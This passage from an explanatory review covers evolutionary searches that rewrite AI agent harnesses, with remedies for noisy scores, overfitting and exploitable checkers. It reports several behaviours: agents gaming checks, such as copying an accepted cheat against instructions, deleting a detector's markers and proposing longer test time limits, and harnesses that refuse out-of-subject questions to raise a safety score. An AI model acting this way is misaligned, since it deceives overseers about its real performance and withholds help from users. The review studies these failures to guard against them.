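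The claim that capability held steady or improved also overstates the DROP results. The safest evolved harness scored 62.0% on DROP, while the best starting design scored 78.0%. Another evolved harness reached 79.0%, but its safety score was only 46.4%. The search did not find a harness that was best on both measures.

Adding a safety score also gave the search something new to exploit. One harness from the GPQA search scored 95.2% on safety, the highest of all, but only 49.6% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that some harnesses refused any question outside their subject. An agent that refuses everything is safe by this measure but useless. The researchers excluded such harnesses by checking helpfulness, which the search did not score. Even so, the evolved MMLU harness in the table is almost 11 points less helpful than the starting design, so some of its safety may also come from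 refusing too much.

The results show that selection can make a harness safer on a given test. But safety scores can have proxy gaps too, so we still need to ask what the test misses.

### Do exploits spread to descendants?

A lucky score disappears when the developer tests the agent again, and the agent's children don't inherit it. But they do inherit an exploit in the harness, and the higher score it brings, because each child keeps whatever the proposer doesn't change.

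The replicator equation shows how this would play out with agents A and B. Suppose each starts with half of the population, no new versions appear, and their shares grow in proportion to their measured success rates of 50% and 55%:

| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agent B | 50% | 72% | 95% |
| Average measured success | 52.5% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| Average true success | 47.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% |

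The measured average rises in every round while the true average falls. Mutation may not fix this, because a child of B without the exploit would lose 10 points on the checker, and greedy acceptance would reject it unless the same edit also brought more than 10 points of real improvement. An archive at least preserves versions from before the exploit, so a developer who discovers the exploit can go back to one of them.

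Real searches don't always follow this pattern. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking became less common along a line of descent. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that improves programs. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested agents from the run on writing code for graphics processors, a kind of task not used in selection. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

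The way AIDE² selects agents may explain this. While an agent works on a task, it sees only a public score, but the search keeps or discards it according to a private score on data it never saw. An exploit that raises only the public score doesn't help an agent get selected, and it hurts the agent's chances if a more honest solution would have done better on the private data. The selection rule therefore probably discouraged reward hacking, even though the search never measured it. The evidence comes from one run and one kind of task, and the private score would not penalise an exploit that worked on both sets of data.

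An exploit could also spread between branches if the proposer reads about it. Many searches show the proposer earlier versions with their scores, so an exploit that raised a score looks worth copying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something similar in teams of agents, though without evolution. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so only a program that cheated could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected.

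Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but 68% did so when they were also told that an audit had reversed the decision. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

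Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents shown an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those shown an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An evolutionary search usually starts new model sessions and passes on code and records, so the notes result may be closer to what happens between generations. But a record that includes the exploit's code would pass on more than notes do.

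Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found a different pattern, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying exploits far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. The design of Vaid's problems also matters, because cheating was the only way to pass them, while in most harness searches an honest improvement can raise the score too.

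These results give a developer a reason to be careful with an archive after finding an exploit. Lowering the score of the version that contains the exploit stops selection from favouring that version, but a proposer that reads the archive can still see how the exploit worked. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. In an evolutionary search, the developer would also have to check the version's descendants, which may have inherited the exploit before anyone noticed it.

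## What makes the search more reliable?

No single remedy deals with noise, overfitting and the proxy gap together. The table sorts the main remedies by the fault they mostly address:

| Remedy | Fault | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the incumbent again beside each candidate | Noise | Common practice, with mixed results in one small test |
| Racing and staged tests | Noise | Tested in harness search and algorithm design |
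| Measuring the gain that appears by chance | Noise | Tested in model training; few harness searches report it |
| Limits on edits and acceptance (RRSI) | Overfitting and noise | Tested in three fields, with two searches in each |
| Having a model judge the code | Noise and cost | Tested, with mixed results |
| Hidden or protected checks | Proxy gap | Individual cases and one long run |
| Several objectives | Proxy gap | Tested for safety, with side effects |
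| Readable history and review of changes | Overfitting and proxy gap | Individual cases |

### Testing the incumbent again

If an incumbent's stored score was high by luck, better candidates can lose to it. To prevent this, *Prompt2Skill* (2026) tests the incumbent and its candidates on the same fresh batch of tasks in each round. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent rewrites itself overnight, and the new version and the previous night's version attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds. A version that does well must pass a confirmation test before the agent keeps it.

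Retesting makes the comparison fairer, but it can let more bad changes through. When Hu and Tang drew new tasks for every round, greedy acceptance kept twice as many changes and the final gain was smaller. Retesting therefore probably needs a stricter acceptance rule. For example, *SAGE* (2026) limits how many solved tasks an edit may break, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) spreads a single error allowance over a whole search.

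The final score should also come from a fresh test. In a small check with eight parent versions, *Third Eye* (2026) found that choosing among three candidates and reporting the chosen one's score from the same results overstated that score by 2.09 points. There was no overstatement with only one candidate, since there was no choice to make.

### Racing and staged tests

A search wastes runs if a clearly bad candidate attempts every task. Racing stops testing a candidate once it is almost certainly worse than a rival, an idea that *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) traces to work by Maron and Moore in 1993. Successive halving is a simpler method that drops a fixed share of the candidates at set points. Suppose a search has eight candidates and 64 tasks:

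1. Run all eight on 4 tasks and keep the best four.
2. Run those four on 12 more tasks and keep the best two.
3. Run those two on the other 48 tasks and keep the better one.

This takes 176 runs instead of 512, and the two finalists still attempt every task.

*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added both methods to three systems in which language models write algorithms for problems such as packing bins and planning routes. Its racing version drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows it is worse, so candidates that perform similarly get more tests. With equal budgets, both methods gave more consistent results on held-out problems than any fixed number of tests per candidate.

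*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied racing to agents. In each round, a proposer writes four candidates from the same parent. At every stage, the parent and the surviving candidates attempt the same new batch of tasks, and the weakest candidates drop out. The parent stays in throughout, and a candidate replaces it only if it has a higher total score. Racing cut the number of validation runs by 60% and still found candidates close to the best.

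The same study separates using tasks to score harnesses from using them to guide the proposer's edits. More tasks make scores less noisy, but giving the proposer records from more tasks can make its edits worse. On SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a set of software issues, AHE's harness scored 63.0% when the search had 80 training tasks and 57.7% when it had 200. When a language model picked the 40 most useful of 160 records, the resulting harness beat one based on all 160 by 3.4 points. A harness based on a random 40 of 80 records did slightly worse than one based on all 80, so the choice of records mattered more than their number.

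Liu and colleagues therefore rank the records by how useful they are and how many different failures they cover. They give the four candidates the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the ranking, and use the race to choose between them. Under this method, the score rose from 64.3% with 40 tasks to 68.3% with 200.

*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out that early elimination can drop the better candidate when partial results don't predict the full result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, took its first 60 tasks from only two software projects, so a candidate that was good at other projects could have dropped out early. Drawing each batch at random from the full set of tasks makes this less likely.

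### Measuring the gain that appears by chance

A null control measures noise directly by testing a case where no real improvement is possible. A real gain has to exceed any gain that appears in the control. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Phantom Gains* to check self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They put an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained models. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the untrained copy appeared to learn six of 200 maths problems and forget nine.

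Another common measure takes the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training and counts how many it solves at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. The untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 such problems, or 28%, each through a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced this figure to zero, but when Xu and colleagues compared the untrained model with itself 110 times, the figure averaged 5.8%. One self-training run had scored 4.8% on the same measure, so its apparent gain was no larger than chance would produce.

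A null result is also a noisy estimate, so it needs repeating. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine evaluations to bring the estimate reliably within 2 percentage points of the value from all eleven available.

Real gains were still detectable with a good null. Xu and colleagues pooled the eleven evaluations and tested each problem separately, and they found no false gains for the untrained model. Training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved performance on at most two.

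These experiments changed the model's weights, but a harness search can use the same idea if the null baseline goes through the same selection step. Suppose scores from reruns of mini-SWE-agent on the same 50 bugs have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the search included four unchanged copies in each of ten rounds, the highest of their 40 scores would be about 11 points above the agent's true success rate on those bugs. This test accounts only for noise, because copies of the starting harness contain no edits that could overfit or exploit the checker.

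### How RRSI limits the search

In machine learning, regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. RRSI, which Xia and colleagues developed at Google Cloud AI Research with three universities, applies similar limits to a harness search. The proposer can still change any part of the harness, but RRSI restricts how much the proposer can change at once and which changes are kept.

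Three rules apply to the proposals. The first is an edit budget, which caps the number of separate changes in one candidate and shrinks over the run. In round t of T, it is

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

rounded to a whole number. In the coding searches, the budget falls from four edits to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates can combine changes that depend on each other, while later ones show more clearly which edit caused a gain.

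For every edit it tests, RRSI also records the component changed, the idea behind the edit, the code, the effect on score and cost, and the outcome. The proposer reads this record, so it is less likely to retest a failed idea, which could then score well by luck. If three rounds bring no gain beyond noise, one of the next two candidates must change a component that the search hasn't tried.

Four more rules decide what the harness keeps:

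- A critic, which is another language model, reads each candidate's code before testing. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A rejected edit never gets a score, so a high one can't tempt the search into keeping it.
- The noise band comes from running the unchanged starting harness several times. On Terminal-Bench, with 178 attempts per evaluation, it was three passes, or 1.7 points. A candidate can't score more than this below the best version kept so far.
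- The cost rule lets a candidate use more tokens only if its gain exceeds the noise band. In coding, the limit is 10% more tokens plus 25% for each extra pass.
- Pruning lists components that have produced no measured gain for four or five rounds, and asks the proposer to delete them.

Two candidates from the first coding round show how these rules work together. Both reminded the agent to check its work before finishing. One gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens, well under its limit of 185%, so RRSI accepted it. The other gained three passes, within the noise band, and used 26% more tokens, so RRSI rejected it. Greedy acceptance would have counted it as an improvement.

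Lock-in can still happen with the noise band. The minimum score never falls during a run, so an incumbent that scored high by luck can make it harder for later candidates to be accepted.

### Smaller gains in the search, larger gains elsewhere

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with the unevolved harness and four other methods, all with Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of candidates. Meta-Harness gives its proposer all earlier code, scores and run records, TTHE keeps several harnesses and has a model choose between them, and HarnessX builds harnesses from modular parts. The fourth was AHE. Every search used 120 legal tasks. The other columns show held-out legal tasks and three benchmarks of other professional work:

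| Score (%) | Selection set | Held-out legal tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 89.4 | 86.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 |

RRSI gained the least on the selection set and the most on all three new benchmarks. Its average on those benchmarks rose from 39.7% to 43.6%, while no other method gained more than 1 point. On the held-out legal tasks, all five methods improved by about 2 points, so a developer who had tested only on those tasks would have seen almost no difference between the methods.

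The paper's abstract gives 4.3 points as the largest gain on a new benchmark, but the gain on JobBench is 4.7 points. The 4.3-point figure matches the gain on Frontier-Eng, a set of engineering problems on which a separate search raised the score from 17.7% to 22.0%. Simulators grade the engineering designs, so that gain can't come from writing in a style that a judge model scores highly. In coding, the search gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench, which it used for selection, and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

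Xia and colleagues also ran every RRSI search a second time, which few studies do. Scores improved again on all the benchmarks, and the average on the three professional ones was 43.7%. The paper reports repeats only for RRSI, so the scores of the other four methods are less certain.

The final harnesses may explain why the results differ. RRSI accepted four edits from the 32 candidates it tested on legal work. One made the agent recheck its coverage before finishing, and the others added checks that read the finished file back and looked for missing items. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading criteria. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions that the agent had to read on every task, though some applied only to marking up changes in a document.

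Removing RRSI's rules in groups gives some idea of what each group adds:

| | Selection set (%) | New benchmarks, average (%) | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Evolution without any of the rules | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Without the proposal rules | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Without the acceptance rules | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

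Both groups seem to help, but the experiment doesn't show which rules within them matter. The critic may have contributed little directly. In one coding search, it rejected one of 38 candidates, and only because the edit changed a different component from the one it named.

The full method used 36% fewer tokens than evolution without the rules according to these figures, or 30% fewer according to the abstract. It still used 55% more than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues accept that some of the gain comes from this extra computation. But the extra computation can't explain RRSI's lead over the other four methods, because they all used more tokens and transferred less well.

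### Having a model judge the code

RRSI still runs every candidate on the full selection set. A language model can instead compare two agents by reading their code, which costs much less. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses this method in SIFT, a search for coding agents that edit themselves. A judge model reads the complete code of a new agent and an earlier one and picks the better, without access to benchmark tasks or results. Each new agent is compared with up to ten of the strongest earlier agents.

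SIFT turns these wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the model assumes that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The model fits the strengths to all the results together, so a win against a strong agent counts for more. SIFT chooses parents by combining this ranking with a ranking by test score, and favours agents it has used less often as parents. A promising agent can become a parent before it has been tested.

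Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. With o3-mini doing the tasks, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 29.8% without a judge. Three more searches with a judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, but the paper reports only one search without a judge.

The experiment on Terminal-Bench shows how a judge can protect against lucky scores. Fu and colleagues took the best agents from a search with a judge and a search without one, then ran each agent three times on the full benchmark:

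| Tasks solved (%) | During the search, 50 tasks | Full benchmark, 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28 | 29.2 |
| Judge's first choice | 36 | 36.7 |
| Top scorer, search with a judge | 38 | 28.1 |
| Top scorer, search without a judge | 38 | 29.2 |

Both top scorers had gained 10 points during the search but turned out no better than the starting agent, while the judge's first choice kept its gain. The judge had noticed that one top scorer's main addition, a step for checking its own work, was switched off by default and so probably did nothing, which no test score could have shown.

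But a judge has its own biases. If it prefers code that looks careful but works badly, it will make the same mistake in every comparison, so more comparisons won't help. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, used a SIFT-style judge to pick one of seven candidates in each round. The chosen agent improved on two benchmarks but fell from 64% to 46% on Polyglot. This was a single run that used the judge alone, while SIFT also tests its agents.

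The judge's input and ability matter too. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, rankings based on complete code had a correlation of 0.68 with test scores, compared with 0.40 for rankings based on lists of edits. On Terminal-Bench, the weaker GPT-5 ranked the whole group about as well as GPT-5.4, but among its own top five it ordered only half of the pairs correctly. A weaker judge may be good enough for choosing parents but not for choosing the final agent.

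### Predicting an edit's effect before running it

A simple formula can also score an edit before the search runs it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tests 96 edits to a coding agent, then fits a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the change in code. In each later step, the model proposes eight edits, and the search runs only the one with the highest predicted score.

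The predictions were weak, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured scores. Even so, picking the best of eight helped. The table gives average held-out scores over twelve runs, with the same number of tests for both methods:

| Tasks solved (%) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
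| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |

The method's lead over Huxley-Gödel selection is small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points worse to 4.7 points better. The method uses more than 80% of its tests to fit the formula, and Darzi and colleagues fitted a new one for every run. It would save more in a long search or if one formula worked for several searches.

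### Improving without any test scores

Ren and colleagues remove task scores from the search altogether. Their method, ELITE, repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Automatic checks discard versions that don't run or that break a required interface.
4. The model reads the remaining versions, decides which changes fit together, and writes them into one new agent. This replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks of the same kind.

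Without scores, no candidate can win through a lucky one. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which both used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro for selection. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three searches:

| | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
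| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. Overfitting can't explain all of the difference, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, without using any results from those tasks. The starting agent probably had a fault that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro, since six of ELITE's first seven edits raised the score there to between 77% and 83%.

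ELITE's advantage on the other two benchmarks is better evidence that a search can go wrong by relying on scores. Ren and colleagues also tried choosing one of the seven versions by its test score instead of combining them. In a single run, the chosen version scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

A search without scores can't detect when an edit has made the agent worse. In the run described in most detail in the paper, two of the five accepted updates lowered performance on SWE-bench Pro. Without the automatic checks, the final agents did worse than the starting one on all three benchmarks. ELITE may work best where a language model can recognise good code by reading it. There is less reason to expect the same result for a prompt or a legal skill, whose effects are harder to predict from the text.

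### Protecting the scorer

None of these methods corrects a checker that passes bad work. The simplest protection is to stop the agent from editing the checker. In SIFT's runs on Polyglot, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed longer time limits or more retries for the tests. Fu and colleagues blocked these changes by restricting which files the agent could edit and rejecting any patch to the test code, but they didn't measure how much these restrictions changed the results.

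Hiding part of the evaluation from the agent protects against exploits that need no access to the checker's code. The best evidence comes from AIDE², whose agents became less prone to reward hacking while a private score decided which ones survived, though this was only one run. The agent must also be unable to tamper with anything the hidden check depends on. In the DGM's hallucination experiment, the agent couldn't see the detector but could still delete the markers that the detector looked for.

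Using several objectives helps when the developer knows what the main score leaves out. *MO-CAPO* (2026) compares new prompts with the current best ones on several measures at once, and tests weak prompts on less data. AgentBreeder's results support scoring safety as well as ability. But some of its harnesses refused too much, so a developer should keep at least one measure, such as helpfulness, out of the search as a check.

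A readable history makes it easier to find an exploit and trace the versions that inherited it. RRSI's record links each change to its purpose, code and measured effect, so a reviewer can see what the search accepted and why. The evidence that review works comes mostly from individual cases, which don't show how many exploits reviewers miss. People found the DGM's deleted markers by reading the code, and SIFT's judge found the disabled checking step the same way.

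### What to report about an evolved agent

These results suggest a short standard for anyone who publishes or buys an evolved agent. A report should include:

- Scores on held-out tasks and on at least one different benchmark, since RRSI's advantage barely appeared on held-out tasks from the same one.
- The selection score beside the held-out score, with the number of candidates tested, so that readers can see the inflation.
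- The starting agent's results under the same conditions, and its results with as much computation per task as the evolved agent uses.
- At least two complete searches, with an independent test of each final agent.
- The gain that the same selection procedure produces from unchanged copies of the starting agent, with a range from repeated trials.
- The tasks that the agent can no longer solve, and any change in safety or cost.
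- What the agent could see and edit, the full list of accepted changes, and any exploits that the developers found.
- For claims that an agent has become better at improving itself, a comparison of the old and new improvers from the same starting code with the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found that 23 of 26 studies with such claims reported some comparison involving the improver, but the comparisons answered different questions.
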